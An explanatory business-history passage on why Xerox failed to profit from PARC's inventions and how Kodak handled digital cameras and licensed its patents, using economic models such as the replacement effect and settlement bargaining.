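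Xerox had no organisation for turning PARC's prototypes into products until 1976. By then about 200 Altos were in use at PARC and other Xerox divisions, and PARC proposed a version for mass production, the Alto III. Xerox turned it down on 18 August 1976. A year earlier it had shut down SDS, the computer company that had cost it $900 million, which probably made another expensive computer project hard to approve.

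The researchers then spent much of their time trying to persuade the rest of the company. They demonstrated the Alto, Ethernet and the laser printer to Xerox's managers from around the world at a 1977 meeting in Florida. The audience was impressed, but Jack Goldman, the research chief who had set up PARC, recalled that "the battle was won, but the patient died". Tesler spent a year flying around the country with the Notetaker, a battery-powered portable computer that PARC built in 1978. One executive would promise that Xerox would buy 20,000 if Tesler talked to somebody in Virginia, who would send him on to somebody in Connecticut, and he never got them all into one meeting.

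Meanwhile, a new office products division in Dallas was selling a simpler machine that only did word processing. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom report that resistance from corporate executives delayed more advanced products. In 1979 Xerox used Ethernet to link word processors and printers, and in April 1981 it introduced the Star, a commercial successor to the Alto.

The Star was a more polished computer than the Alto, with a screen that resembled a desktop and icons for files, folders and printers. It cost $16,995, but a useful system also needed a network and a shared printer, which brought the price for three users to over $100,000. Customers couldn't add other companies' equipment or software. Xerox sold the Star mainly to the thousand largest American companies, through a direct sales force with its own repair engineers, much as it sold copiers.

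Apple released the Lisa, the first rival discussed here with a similar interface, in 1983. Xerox therefore had a lead of about ten years, but for eight of them it had no product to sell. The Star had been on the market for only about four months when IBM introduced its much more open personal computer.

### Business models as filters

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom think Xerox's managers misjudged PARC's inventions because copiers had been so successful. They define a business model by what it has to settle:

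- what the product does for its users
- which customers it is for, and how they pay
- which activities and assets the company needs to make and deliver it
- what it costs and how much profit it could earn
- how the company fits in with suppliers, partners and rivals
- how it will keep an advantage over those rivals

In this account, an invention's economic value depends on how a company chooses to make money from it. The Xerox 914 copier was nearly worthless to anyone who planned to sell the machine and its supplies, but very valuable to a company that charged by the page.

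According to this argument, nobody can list all the possible business models for a new technology in advance, so managers rely on rules of thumb based on what has already worked. At Xerox, a promising product was a complete system that used Xerox's own technology, was sold to large organisations by Xerox's salespeople and brought in money for as long as the customer used it. Managers could recognise the value of inventions that fitted this pattern, but they tended to overlook those that would have made money as cheap components or through other companies' products.

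IBM and its consultants made the same kind of mistake about the 914, and Haloid benefited from it. The theory is therefore about successful companies in general and doesn't require Xerox's managers to have been unusually foolish.

### The researchers who left

Many of PARC's researchers grew tired of waiting and started companies. Chesbrough identified 35 companies that commercialised technology from Xerox's laboratories over the 20 years from 1979. Each was a new legal entity, employed at least one former Xerox researcher, and used technology that a Xerox laboratory had worked on for at least a year. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom's 2002 paper follows and compares six of them.

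| Company | Technology | How it sold the technology | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3Com (1979) | Ethernet | Network cards for IBM PCs, through independent resellers | Worth about $17 billion in June 2000 |
| Metaphor (1982) | Graphical tool for searching company databases | Complete systems with its own hardware and sales force | IBM bought it in 1991 for less than investors had put in |
| Adobe (1983) | Software that describes a page to a printer | Licences to computer and printer makers | Worth over $15 billion in June 2000 |
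| SynOptics (1985) | Faster Ethernet | Equipment for wiring that IBM's customers already had, through resellers | Succeeded |
| Documentum (1990) | Software for managing documents | Software for customers' existing computers, partly through Xerox's sales force | Worth $323 million after its first day of trading in 1996 |
| LiveWorks (1992) | Linked electronic whiteboards | Complete systems, through Xerox's sales force | Closed in 1997 after losing tens of millions |

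Xerox itself was worth about $13 billion in June 2000, less than either 3Com or Adobe.

The founders of 3Com, Adobe and SynOptics didn't begin with the business models in the table. Metcalfe expected 3Com to have its own sales force. After leaving Xerox, he and his wife compiled a directory of companies that sold local networks, and through it he learned that independent resellers could do the selling. Adobe's founders, John Warnock and Charles Geschke, planned to sell a complete publishing system with hardware and printers. Steve Jobs of Apple wanted only the software, and they refused at first but later agreed to license it to him. SynOptics planned to run Ethernet over fibre-optic cable, until its founders realised how useful it was that their equipment also worked over IBM's copper wire.

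Metaphor and LiveWorks barely changed their plans. Both sold complete systems of their own, as Xerox did, and both failed.

Xerox's own decisions about these technologies usually made sense for its copier and printer business. It licensed its four Ethernet patents to Metcalfe for a single payment of $1,000. Xerox set the price low because it used many computers from Digital Equipment Corporation and wanted a common way to connect its printers and workstations to them. It joined Digital and Intel in promoting Ethernet as an open standard. Warnock and Geschke argued for more than a year that Xerox should also open up Interpress, the printing software on which Adobe later based its product. Robert Adams, who ran the printing division, couldn't see how Xerox would make money by giving it away. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom concede that he may have been right about Xerox, which sold whole systems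 and might never have profited from an open standard.

The evidence has limits, and the two researchers point out several of them. They chose the six companies to show a variety of approaches, so the four successes don't show how often spin-offs succeed. They also warn against the circular reasoning of calling a business model good because the company using it did well. Some spin-offs tried new models and failed anyway. The market values come from one day near the end of the dot-com boom, after many years of growth, and are a poor guide to what Xerox could have earned by keeping the technology.

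David Liddle, a founder of Metaphor, rejected Chesbrough and Rosenbloom's account of his company. He said that in 1982 there were no common standards and no packaged software to build on, so a company with his product had to make the whole system and sell it through knowledgeable salespeople. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom answer that Adobe faced much the same situation a year later. That is a fair reply, but Adobe had a customer like Jobs pushing it towards a better plan, and Metaphor may not have had one.

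Chesbrough later analysed all 35 companies in *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies* and found that the larger Xerox's initial share of a company, the worse the company tended to do. He attributes this to the way Xerox managed the companies rather than to its ownership as such. Another possibility is that Xerox kept large shares in the companies that outside investors didn't want. Documentum is an exception. Xerox owned more than 30% of it when it went public, and that stake was worth about $100 million or more by the end of the first day.

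### The laser printer

PARC's laser printer was a great commercial success for Xerox. It printed computer output using much of the same machinery as a copier. Customers who bought or leased a fast one would run it all day, and Xerox could charge them for service and supplies. Personal computers gave people more to print. Douglas Fairbairn, a former PARC technician, joked that PARC had probably generated more paper than any other office, because anyone could print 30 copies of a report by pressing a button.

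Estimates of what the laser printer earned are rough. IEEE Spectrum's 1985 history reports that profits from laser printing had already repaid Xerox's investment in PARC's first decade, with interest. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell later wrote that the printer "made billions for Xerox" and paid for every other PARC project many times over. ETHW (2012), a website on the history of engineering, reproduces that passage from a blog. The Computer History Museum's *Xerox PARC* also mentions billions, but for the combined sales of several PARC inventions. The safest conclusions are that the printer brought in billions in sales and a profit well above the cost of PARC.

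Even the laser printer met resistance inside Xerox. Starkweather's first boss told him to work on something else because lasers were too expensive, and he got a transfer to PARC by threatening to quit. In 1972 a government laboratory asked for bids to build five laser printers. An executive with a background in accounting refused to let Xerox bid, because it might lose $150,000 if the printers broke down as often as copiers. Two years later a committee was about to choose a different printing technology. Goldman flew the vice presidents for planning and marketing to California on a Monday night, showed them the laser printer and had them back for the committee's meeting on Wednesday morning. The first commercial model still didn't appear until 1977, because Xerox insisted on building it into a new series of machines instead of an existing copier.

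The history of the laser printer partly supports Chesbrough and Rosenbloom. The printer suited Xerox's business model and made the company a lot of money. But despite the good fit, Xerox's managers were slow to see the printer's value, and without Goldman they might have missed it. The fit probably also affected which part of the market Xerox went after. Xerox started with large, fast printers, while Adobe's software went into the smaller ones that companies such as Apple and Hewlett-Packard sold for use with personal computers.

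### Apple's visits to PARC

In 1979 Xerox bought a small stake in Apple, then a private company, and in return let Apple's staff see PARC's work. Xerox later dated Jobs's visit to November 1979, while the Computer History Museum dates it to December, and there may have been more than one visit. Adele Goldberg, a PARC researcher, at first refused to demonstrate Smalltalk, the programming system that ran the Alto's windows, because she suspected Apple would take the technology. Her managers overruled her.

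Apple got the visit in exchange for letting Xerox invest, and Xerox would gain only if Apple's shares rose. Apple didn't receive a finished product. The museum says the visit reinforced similar work already under way at Apple, and that Apple's engineers wrote the Lisa's interface from scratch. IEEE Spectrum's 1985 history says Jobs conceived the Lisa during the tour. Brock's account falls between the two and says Jobs had what he later called an epiphany, which redirected work at a company already making computers.

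Apple probably gained more from hiring PARC's people than from looking at their machines. Tesler left for Apple in 1980, and others followed. He recalled that Bob Taylor, who ran PARC's Computer Science Laboratory, insisted PARC had "all the smart people", but Tesler had met Apple's engineers and thought there were hundreds of equally good people elsewhere. Charles Simonyi, who had written the Alto's popular word processor, Bravo, went to Microsoft and worked on turning it into Word. Xerox could have kept visitors out, but it could not easily stop departing staff from using what they had learned. Once the Star went on sale in 1981, anyone could study its icons and windows.

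### Xerox sues Apple

In March 1988 Apple sued Microsoft and Hewlett-Packard for copying the look of the Lisa and Macintosh, which Apple claimed as its original work. Xerox sued Apple in December 1989. Xerox sought $100 million in royalties that other companies had paid Apple and $50 million in damages, according to Tech Monitor, a trade publication.

In March 1990, Judge Vaughn Walker of the U.S. District Court, N.D. California, dismissed five of Xerox's six claims against Apple (*Xerox Corp. v. Apple Computer, Inc*, 1990). Apple had held a licence since June 1981 to help put a version of Smalltalk on its own hardware, but Xerox had never licensed the Star to it. Xerox could have sued for infringement, the usual remedy. Instead it asked the court to cancel Apple's copyright registrations, and the judge found that Congress had given courts no power to do this. He dismissed the unfair competition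 claims because buyers weren't confused about whether Apple or Xerox had made an Apple computer. Xerox could not rely on state law either, because federal copyright law already covered the dispute.

In its remaining claim, Xerox asked the court to declare it the sole owner of the Star. Walker thought Xerox had no reasonable fear of a lawsuit from Apple, but he gave the company a few more weeks to find evidence that it did. Xerox said it would appeal the dismissal of its other claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most of Xerox's Suit Against Apple Is Thrown Out* (1990).

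The ruling therefore didn't decide whether Apple had copied Xerox. An infringement suit would have been difficult too. Xerox never alleged that it had published Smalltalk or registered a copyright in it, and it registered the Star only in 1986, five years after publishing it. Copyright protects a work's particular form, not the idea behind it, so Xerox might have protected the Star's exact screens but probably not the idea of icons and windows. In Teece's terms, the appropriability regime was loose, and Xerox's best protection would have been to sell a successful product early.

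### Did Xerox fumble?

Xerox's refusal of the Alto III looks much more reasonable given hardware prices at the time. The refusal is the main evidence for the popular view that Xerox invented the personal computer and was too slow or too blind to sell it. If memory prices halved every two years, an illustrative rate, memory that cost $100 when the first Alto ran in 1973 would have cost about $31 at the time of the refusal and a little over $2 when Apple launched the Macintosh in January 1984. Other parts probably got cheaper more slowly. David Thornburg, a PARC researcher, remembered that the mouse was too expensive for a mass market and was the least reliable part of the Alto. The repair room kept the good ones in a shoebox and the bad ones in a 50-gallon drum.

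PARC's own plan supports this defence. The researchers were aiming for a computer that would make economic sense 10 to 15 years later, around 1983 to 1988. Apple, which had no copier business to distract it, started selling a similar machine, the Lisa, near the start of that period, and it failed commercially. The Computer History Museum blames its high price and poor performance. The cheaper Macintosh came a year later. A mass-market Alto in 1976 would probably have lost a great deal of money.

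Other companies did succeed in selling expensive personal computers. Apollo, founded in 1980, and Sun, founded in 1982, built businesses on powerful workstations for engineers and scientists, who could justify the cost more easily than office staff. Xerox had a working machine years before either company existed, but it aimed the Star at offices.

Hardware prices also explain very little about Ethernet and Adobe's software, which were relatively cheap products that became more valuable as other companies sold more computers and printers. Xerox could have sold network cards or licensed fonts without waiting for the Star to become affordable, but its managers were thinking about complete systems. Memory prices better explain what happened in 1976, while Chesbrough and Rosenbloom's theory better explains the 1980s.

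Xerox probably missed out on profit more than on dominance. If it had sold an affordable, open computer in 1981, it would have been in much the same position as IBM, which did so and still lost its dominance.

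## An invention that destroys its owner's profits: Kodak's digital camera

Personal computers did little harm to Xerox's copier business, but the digital camera threatened Kodak's main source of profit, because customers who used one stopped buying film. George Eastman, Kodak's founder, expected every camera to use at least twenty spools of film. He cut the price of a Kodak camera from $25 in 1888 to $1 in 1900 so that more people would buy film, according to *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025), a history of the company's decline.

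Film was also very hard to copy. *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (Shih, 2016) describes how a factory coated rolls of plastic with up to 24 layers of chemicals at 300 feet a minute, then cut and packed them, all in the dark. Only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert had the skill and scale to challenge Kodak seriously.

Many people believe that Kodak's managers suppressed the digital camera because they saw it would destroy the company's film profits. Economists have a theory of why a company might do that, and a good argument for why it might develop the invention instead.

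### The replacement effect

Suppose a company earns 100 a year from film, and digital cameras would earn 60 a year for whoever sold them. The table shows what the film company and a newcomer would earn in three situations, assuming that newcomers stay out if the film company moves first.

| Situation | Film company | Newcomer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody sells digital cameras | 100 | 0 |
| The film company replaces film with digital cameras | 60 | 0 |
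| A newcomer sells digital cameras and the film company stays with film | 20 | 60 |

A newcomer gains 60 in profit by launching a digital camera, while the film company loses 40. Economists call the incumbent's weaker incentive the replacement effect, because the new product's profit replaces profit the incumbent already earns. The idea goes back to Kenneth Arrow's 1962 essay *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*.

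The incentive reverses if newcomers will enter the market anyway. Film will then earn only 20, so the film company gains 40 by moving to digital. If it thinks newcomers will enter with probability p, it can expect film to earn 100 − 80p. When p is above one half, that is less than the 60 it can earn from digital.

Whether to move also depends on when newcomers arrive. A company that moves today gives up 40 a year until they arrive and gains 40 a year afterwards. At a discount rate of 10%, moving today is better than never moving only if they arrive within about seven years (ln 2 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 6.9). Waiting until just before they arrive would be better still, but the company would have to know the date and be able to catch up quickly.

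Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made the opposing argument in 1982. If a single patent controlled digital photography, a film company that bought it could leave it unused and keep earning 100 a year. If a newcomer bought it instead, the film company would earn 20 and the newcomer 60. The patent is therefore worth 80 a year to the film company and 60 to the newcomer. An incumbent will outbid a newcomer whenever one company controlling both products would earn more than two competing companies would earn together, and here 100 is more than 60 + 20. Economists call this pre-emption. Jennifer Reinganum showed the following year that the incumbent's advantage can disappear when nobody knows who will invent the product or when, because a company that still profits from the old product has less reason to hurry.

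Pre-emption works only if the incumbent can buy or invent something that will keep all competitors out of the market, whereas the replacement effect requires only a profitable old product, which Kodak had.

### Sasson's camera

Steven Sasson, a young electrical engineer, had been at Kodak for about a year when his supervisor, Gareth Lloyd, asked him to find a use for a new light sensor, the charge-coupled device. Bell Labs had invented it, and the chip maker Fairchild was selling a version with 10,000 pixels. In his lecture at the UVA School of Medicine (2019), Sasson said the conversation with Lloyd lasted about 30 seconds. He had part-time help from two technicians and money only for the sensor, so he took a lens from a bin of used movie-camera parts.

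The camera first worked in December 1975. It weighed about 8.5 pounds and recorded each pixel as a four-digit binary number, from 0000 for black to 1111 for white. The first portrait had no recognisable face because Sasson had reversed the order of the digits, as he explains in PetaPixel's interview *How Steve Sasson Invented the Digital Camera*. Black and white came out correctly because their codes read the same in both directions, but a nearly black 0001 became a mid-grey 1000. He found the mistake in about an hour and fixed it by swapping some wires.

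Sasson demonstrated the camera around Kodak throughout 1976, photographing the people in the room and then showing their picture on a television. They asked why anyone would want to look at photographs that way, when prints were cheap and far sharper, and how long the camera would take to become a consumer product. Kodak's researchers had told him that even its worst film format was equivalent to about 2 million pixels in colour, so he needed 200 times as many pixels as he had. He estimated 15 to 20 years using Moore's law, the tendency of chips to hold twice as many components every couple of years. A 200-fold increase takes between seven and eight doublings, so the estimate was reasonable.

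Kodak patented the camera but didn't sell it because the image was poor, the cost was high and people weren't interested in viewing photographs on a television, all of which was true in 1976. Some managers also disliked the idea itself. An earlier draft of the history, *Kodak’s Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022), reports that when someone asked Douglass Harvey, who ran Sasson's division, whether the work should continue, he replied, "Yes, and I hope you will fail." His reply illustrates the replacement effect well, although he did support continuing the work.

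### Products before there were buyers

In 1978, Kodak forecast that digital technology would replace film in the 2000s, according to Natalya Vinokurova and Rahul Kapoor. They drew on company archives, annual reports, press coverage and interviews with 23 former Kodak executives and engineers, who had worked there for an average of 23.7 years. The forecast was accurate, as digital cameras first outsold film cameras in 2002. But a large company makes many forecasts, and the ones that come true are the easiest to remember.

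Kodak's spending is stronger evidence of foresight. In 1972 it assigned 22 researchers to develop electronic sensors. According to the 2025 history, they had a working device in 1979, but Vinokurova dates a prototype to 1974 in the Lehigh Business podcast *Natalya Vinokurova on What Happened to Kodak* (2025). In 1986 Kodak built the first sensor with more than a million pixels. The table lists some products that followed from this work.

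| Year | Product | Intended buyers | Price or result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1981 | SP-2000, a movie camera taking over 2,000 images a second | Factories studying fast machinery | $110,000 |
| 1986 | Megaplus, a 1.4-megapixel camera | Scientists and industry | $11,500 to $18,000 |
| 1987 | Transceiver that sent pictures by telephone | News organisations | CBS used it to get pictures out of Beijing in 1989 |
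| 1991 | DCS, Kodak electronics on a Nikon camera | Press and other professional photographers | $20,000 to $25,000; 974 sales by 1994 |
| 1992 | Photo CD, a disc of scanned film images | Households using film | Needed a special player to show images on a television |
| 1994 | QuickTake 100, which Apple sold | Computer owners | 80,000 sales in the first year |

The last of these was Apple's camera for under $1,000. Kodak designed and manufactured it, 18 years after Sasson's demonstrations.

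Consumers had little reason to buy digital cameras before then. In 1981 Sony demonstrated an electronic still camera, the Mavica, and estimated its price at $660, but took about six more years to bring it to market. Canon began selling a 380,000-pixel camera in 1986 for $2,595, and its viewer, printer and telephone transmitter cost another $29,095. At the time, 80% of the film cameras in use had cost less than $50, and they took pictures comparable to those of a digital camera with more than 2 million pixels. Home computers and printers also had to improve. Even in the 1990s, Vinokurova said, printing a large colour image took ten minutes.

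Kodak's choice of products still fits the replacement effect fairly well. Vinokurova and Kapoor write that its managers tried to postpone the digital transition in amateur photography and motion pictures, their most profitable markets. Users of Kodak's Photo CD, for example, still had to buy film. Kodak also hoped the disc's sharp images, with about 18 million pixels each, would make pictures from rival digital cameras look unacceptable.

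Kodak would have made many of the same choices because of hardware prices, even without film profits to protect. Factories and newspapers were among the few customers who would pay $20,000 for a digital camera, so a company with no film business would probably also have sold to them first. The Photo CD is harder to explain by price alone.

Kodak also lost money by investing in digital cameras too early. In 1992 a securities analyst put its operating losses on electronic photography at $200 million to $400 million a year. George Fisher, who became chief executive in 1993 after running the electronics company Motorola, pushed hard into consumer digital cameras. "We thought that digital would come fast," he said later, but it didn't, and the digital division lost a lot of money. Losses this large show that fear of digital cameras did not stop Kodak from investing in them.

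### The market leader that barely broke even

Worldwide sales of digital cameras reached a million a year in 1999. Kodak's EasyShare cameras sold well because they made it easier to move pictures to a computer, and in 2004 and 2005 Kodak had the largest share of the US market. But its digital photography business did not break even until 2003, and its market lead brought in little profit.

Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, attributes the thin margins on digital cameras to their modular design, which let manufacturers assemble them from standard parts that already contained most of the technology. Chip makers sold those parts to anyone who would pay. A good engineer could build a camera without the decades of experience that film required, so competitors entered easily. By the end of 1998, more than 70 companies had entered the market, with over 250 models.

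The camera business went from depending on assets that almost no company but Kodak had to depending on what Teece calls generic assets. Kodak's film factories and network of photo-developing shops had protected it for a century, but they were little use to a maker of digital cameras. Although Kodak developed important sensor technology, it couldn't match the volumes of electronics companies such as Sony, which also put sensors in its video cameras.

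Shih has an interest in this explanation, since it implies that nobody in his job could have made much money, but other evidence supports it. Vinokurova and Kapoor attribute the easy entry to licences for the main components and to contract manufacturers that could build up-to-date cameras for anyone. Kodak was also not alone in expecting poor margins. Gary DiCamillo, head of the instant-film maker Polaroid, said of digital photography in 1997, "I think there's revenue there, but I am not sure about profit."

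Modularity also changes the hypothetical calculation. If competition among newcomers cuts the profit from digital cameras from 60 to 10, a film company that would still earn 20 from film loses 10 by replacing it, even though it knows film is in decline. It does better to wind film down slowly and invest elsewhere. Pre-emption wouldn't have worked either, because no single Kodak invention could keep out dozens of manufacturers, and its patents only earned it fees.

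### Copiers, drugs and printers

Kodak did invest elsewhere. In 1975 it launched the Ektaprint, the first copier to use a microprocessor, which made 70 copies a minute and broke down less often than Xerox's machines. By 1978 Kodak had more than half of the market for high-volume copiers.

Xerox responded by redesigning its machines and factories, and IBM entered the same part of the market in 1982. Kodak's share fell below 20% by 1984. When the Ektaprint copier came out, Kodak had 300 to 500 copier salespeople and 1,400 technicians, compared with 13,500 and 24,000 at Xerox. Kodak's managers at first insisted on selling the machines outright instead of leasing them, as Xerox had done so profitably, and then limited production for fear of being left with expensive stock. The business lost $30 million a year in its first five years and $360 million in 1989, and Kodak sold its copier sales and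 service business in 1996.

The Ektaprint didn't threaten film, so the replacement effect can't explain its failure. EMI's weakness in sales and service is a closer parallel. Kodak's trouble with leasing also resembles Xerox's trouble with anything that didn't work like a copier. Vinokurova and Kapoor call these difficulties adjustment costs, the expense of changing how a company makes money.

Kodak also had trouble adjusting its business to digital photography. Shih explains that film factories were efficient only at high volume, and that yearly sales of one type of film eventually fell below the output of a single batch. Dropping a slow-selling film pushed its remaining users towards digital cameras. Kodak had thousands of employees whose skills didn't suit the new business, and long-serving managers fought for control of digital sales.

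Vinokurova and Kapoor also think Kodak was unlucky. In 1988 it paid $5.1 billion for Sterling Drug, a pharmaceutical company, partly to find medical uses for 500,000 chemicals from its film research. A wave of mergers then created much larger competitors, and Kodak couldn't afford to keep up. It sold Sterling's businesses in 1994. Later it turned to home printers, hoping to profit from ink as it had from film. It launched the printers in 2007, the year Apple introduced the iPhone. Smartphones soon replaced most digital cameras and gave people a way to share pictures without printing them.

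Bad luck probably explains less than this suggests. Kodak sold Sterling's parts for about $6.2 billion, more than it had paid, though that comparison leaves out inflation, interest and Kodak's research spending in between. The merger wave therefore raised Sterling's value, even as it made competing harder. Some analysts doubted the printer plan at the time for reasons unrelated to phones. Kodak charged more than its competitors for the printer and half as much for the ink, and the analysts thought the business needed far more customers than that pricing would attract.

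### Fujifilm

Fujifilm lost its film market to the same technology but survived. It applied its skills in making film to flat-panel screens, drugs and cosmetics, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What's Wrong with This Picture*. It had also tried a product much like the Photo CD, demonstrating a system for viewing film photographs on a television in 1984, two years after Kodak had shown a prototype of the same idea.

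The two companies differed mainly in which businesses they kept. In 1993 Kodak had $9.5 billion of debt, and Fisher thought that film, the only business generating much cash, couldn't also support the chemical and drug businesses. Kodak parted with both and concentrated on photography. Eastman Chemical, the subsidiary it spun off, became a major manufacturer of chemicals, fibres and plastics. Concentrating on digital imaging may have hurt Kodak more than any reluctance to enter it.

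Fujifilm is only one comparison, and it was a smaller company with less to replace. Shih thinks Kodak could have followed a similar path, but only by giving up a great consumer business, which business schools don't teach managers to do.

### Did Kodak hide the camera?

The popular story has some support from people who were there. Digital Camera World's *Kodak didn’t want you to see this* reports that Kodak forbade Sasson to talk about his prototype outside the company until 2001. Snopes, a fact-checking website, quotes a New York Times report that Kodak told Sasson it could sell one of his cameras but wouldn't, because the camera would reduce film sales. That camera can hardly have been the 1975 prototype, which took blurry black-and-white pictures and often broke. Snopes also points out that concern about film sales didn't stop Kodak or Sasson from developing digital cameras.

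Sasson's own accounts of how Kodak treated the prototype are milder. He described the managers' first reaction as curiosity and scepticism. In the lecture he said that Kodak didn't publicly acknowledge the prototype until 2001 and that his technical report sat unread. He was more critical of how Kodak handled the picture transceiver. He said that when CBS wanted to do a news story on it in 1989, Kodak's managers agreed only if the story left out the company's name, because they didn't want to anger film photographers. He also said that senior managers barely knew the product was on sale.

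The public record doesn't fit that last claim well. Kodak launched the transceiver in 1987 as part of the broadest range of electronic still-picture equipment then sold by any manufacturer, and newspapers covered the launch. The transceiver won an Emmy in 1990, which Kodak mentioned in its annual report. Sasson may be right about particular managers, since in a company with more than 100,000 employees, one division can promote a product while another tries to keep it quiet.

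According to Shih, another reason Kodak's managers avoided talking publicly about the decline of film was that they feared shops would give the company's products less shelf space, which would speed up the decline. Outsiders took this silence as proof that the managers hadn't noticed it.

Keeping the prototype secret couldn't have protected film for long. Kodak's patent, public from December 1978, described the camera, and Fairchild sold the sensor openly. Sony showed its own electronic camera less than three years after the patent. Kodak's managers seem to have been reluctant to promote products that would hurt film, and they probably delayed some of them. But if Kodak had started earlier, it would have spent more years selling cameras that few people wanted, then faced the same competition from companies buying the same parts.

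## Patents that earn fees but do not stop rivals: Kodak's licensing

Much of the $3 billion that Kodak collected in licence fees came from companies such as Samsung and LG, whose camera phones were replacing Kodak's cameras. When Kodak had to sell the patents in 2012, they fetched a small fraction of what it had expected.

### How a patent owner gets paid

To collect license fees from a competitor that uses its invention, a company has to make refusing to pay more expensive than paying. One of the strongest threats in the US is a case before the International Trade Commission (ITC), a federal agency that can ban imports of infringing products. A ban is serious for a phone maker with factories abroad.

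Kodak's dispute with Samsung followed the usual steps. Kodak (2010) told its investors that on 17 November 2008 it filed an import complaint at the US International Trade Commission (ITC) and lawsuits in Rochester, New York, and Düsseldorf. Samsung replied with its own import complaint against Kodak and asked a court in Munich to cancel Kodak's German patent. In December 2009 an ITC judge found that Kodak's patents were valid and that Samsung had infringed them. Six days later he recommended an import ban.

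The two companies settled on 8 January 2010, before the full Commission had acted on that advice. They dropped all their cases and signed a cross-licence, which let each company use the other's patents. Samsung had less to offer, so it paid the difference. It had already made a non-refundable payment in December, the month of the judge's ruling.

A simple model explains why such disputes usually end in a fee. Suppose the patent owner would win with probability p. A ban would cost the phone maker L and be worth G to the owner, and each side would spend c on the case. The phone maker should pay any fee up to pL + c, and the owner should accept any fee above pG − c.

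Suppose the patent owner has a 50% chance of winning, a ban would cost the phone maker $400 million, and the case would cost each side $10 million. The phone maker should pay up to $210 million to settle. If the owner doesn't sell phones and would gain only $20 million from a ban, it should accept almost any fee. If it sells competing phones and would gain $600 million, it should hold out for at least $290 million, so the two sides will go to court. Kodak was much closer to the first owner, because it didn't make phones and banning Samsung's would mostly have sent buyers to other phone makers.

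### Thousands of patents in one phone

Even a patent owner that wanted to shut rivals out of the phone market would have struggled. Nokia estimated that as many as 250,000 patents could apply to smartphones, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Lowballing of Kodak's Patent Portfolio*. If each one added a cent to the price, a phone would carry $2,500 in fees. Phone makers avoid this partly because they cross-license their patents and partly because most patents are worth very little.

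So many patents exist that almost every manufacturer infringes somebody else's. A manufacturer that gets a rival's phones banned can expect the rival to seek a ban in return. Kodak was exposed because it still made cameras, and Apple, Fujifilm, Shutterfly and Research in Motion (RIM), the maker of the BlackBerry, all sued it. A company that owns patents but makes nothing doesn't have this problem, because it has no products to ban.

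The sewing machine industry had a similar problem in the 1850s. Inventors held hundreds of overlapping patents, and lawsuits threatened to break up the industry until the main owners pooled their patents in 1856.

### Fees against losses

Kodak earned $1.9 billion from patents between 2008 and 2010, according to Printing Impressions' *Kodak Reaffirms Plan to Be Profitable Starting in 2012*. That was well above the $1.16 billion it spent on research and development in those years. Three deals in 2010 brought in $838 million of the total, as Kodak's *2010 Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2011) records. One of them was worth $550 million, the same amount the press reported for Samsung.

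Licensing fees hid how badly the rest of Kodak was doing. Kodak (2010) reported a pre-tax profit of $132 million for the first nine months of 2010, after a loss of $603 million in the same months of 2009. Kodak's *Form 10-Q* (2011), a quarterly report, lists $810 million in licensing revenue for those nine months of 2010. Without that revenue, Kodak would have lost roughly $680 million before tax, assuming that the licences cost little to sell. Taxes of $223 million, including tax withheld on the fees, turned the pre-tax profit into a loss.

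Kodak's licensing income also fell sharply. In the first half of 2011 it was $27 million, compared with $575 million a year earlier, according to Kodak's *Form 10-Q* (2011) for June. Kodak had told investors to expect an average of $250 million to $350 million a year. Total sales fell from $3,469 million to $2,807 million, and lower licensing income accounted for more than four-fifths of the drop. Most of the licensing money had come as lump sums to settle disputes, so the companies that paid had no reason to pay again soon.

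Kodak's *Form 10-Q* (2012) shows licensing revenue of minus $58 million for the first quarter of 2012, when the company entered bankruptcy, which means Kodak reversed more licensing revenue than it earned. Its operating loss for the quarter was $348 million on sales of $965 million.

### The 218 patent

Much of the fee income depended on US patent 6,292,218, known in the industry as "218". It covers a camera that shows a moving preview on its screen while the user frames a still picture. Nearly every camera phone does this. IEEE Spectrum reports that Kodak used the patent to get $414 million from LG and $550 million from Samsung, together close to a third of its licensing income from 2003 to 2011.

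These payments don't show what the 218 patent was worth on its own. IEEE Spectrum describes Samsung's fee as the price of two patents, but Kodak announced that the companies would have access to each other's patent portfolios.

Kodak filed an import complaint against Apple and RIM on 14 January 2010, six days after it settled with Samsung. It probably expected the patent to bring a similar result, but the outcome was quite different.

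| Date | Who decided | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2009 | ITC judge, in the Samsung case | Kodak's patents valid and infringed |
| December 2010 | US patent office | 218 valid, after two challenges |
| January 2011 | ITC judge, in the Apple and RIM case | No violation |
| June 2011 | Full Commission | Parts of the case go back to a judge |
| May 2012 | A second ITC judge | Some phones infringe, but the claim is invalid |
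| July 2012 | Full Commission | Same result, on modified grounds |

By 2012 the case had come down to claim 15, one of the numbered sentences in which a patent defines what it protects. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Notice of Commission Determination to Review the Initial Remand Determination in Part* (2012) found that RIM's phones and the iPhone 3G infringed the claim, but that it was invalid because a Japanese patent application and another US patent, read together, made it obvious. A patent can't cover something a skilled engineer could easily have worked out from earlier publications. Even if valid, the claim would have given Kodak only limited power over Apple, because the iPhone 3GS and iPhone 4 didn't infringe it.

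Timothy Lynch, Kodak's chief intellectual property officer, said the company was "floored" and that the patent had survived a re-examination only weeks earlier. But Kodak's own statement, reproduced in Engadget's *ITC says again that Apple and RIM don't violate Kodak patent* (2012), dates the patent office's decision to December 2010, about 19 months earlier. Lynch also suggested that Kodak lacked the resources to take the case to the appeals court. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Eastman Kodak Co. v. International Trade Commission* shows that Kodak did appeal, but it gave up the dispute as part of the patent sale.

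LG and Samsung probably couldn't get their money back, since such deals are usually final. In the model's terms, they had paid to avoid the risk of a ban, which was real when they paid.

### The auction

Kodak announced in July 2011 that it was considering selling about 1,100 US digital imaging patents, roughly a tenth of its portfolio. It had good reason to hope for a high price. That year Apple, Microsoft and RIM paid $4.5 billion for the wireless patents of Nortel, a bankrupt Canadian telecoms company, about 4.5 times the pre-sale estimate.

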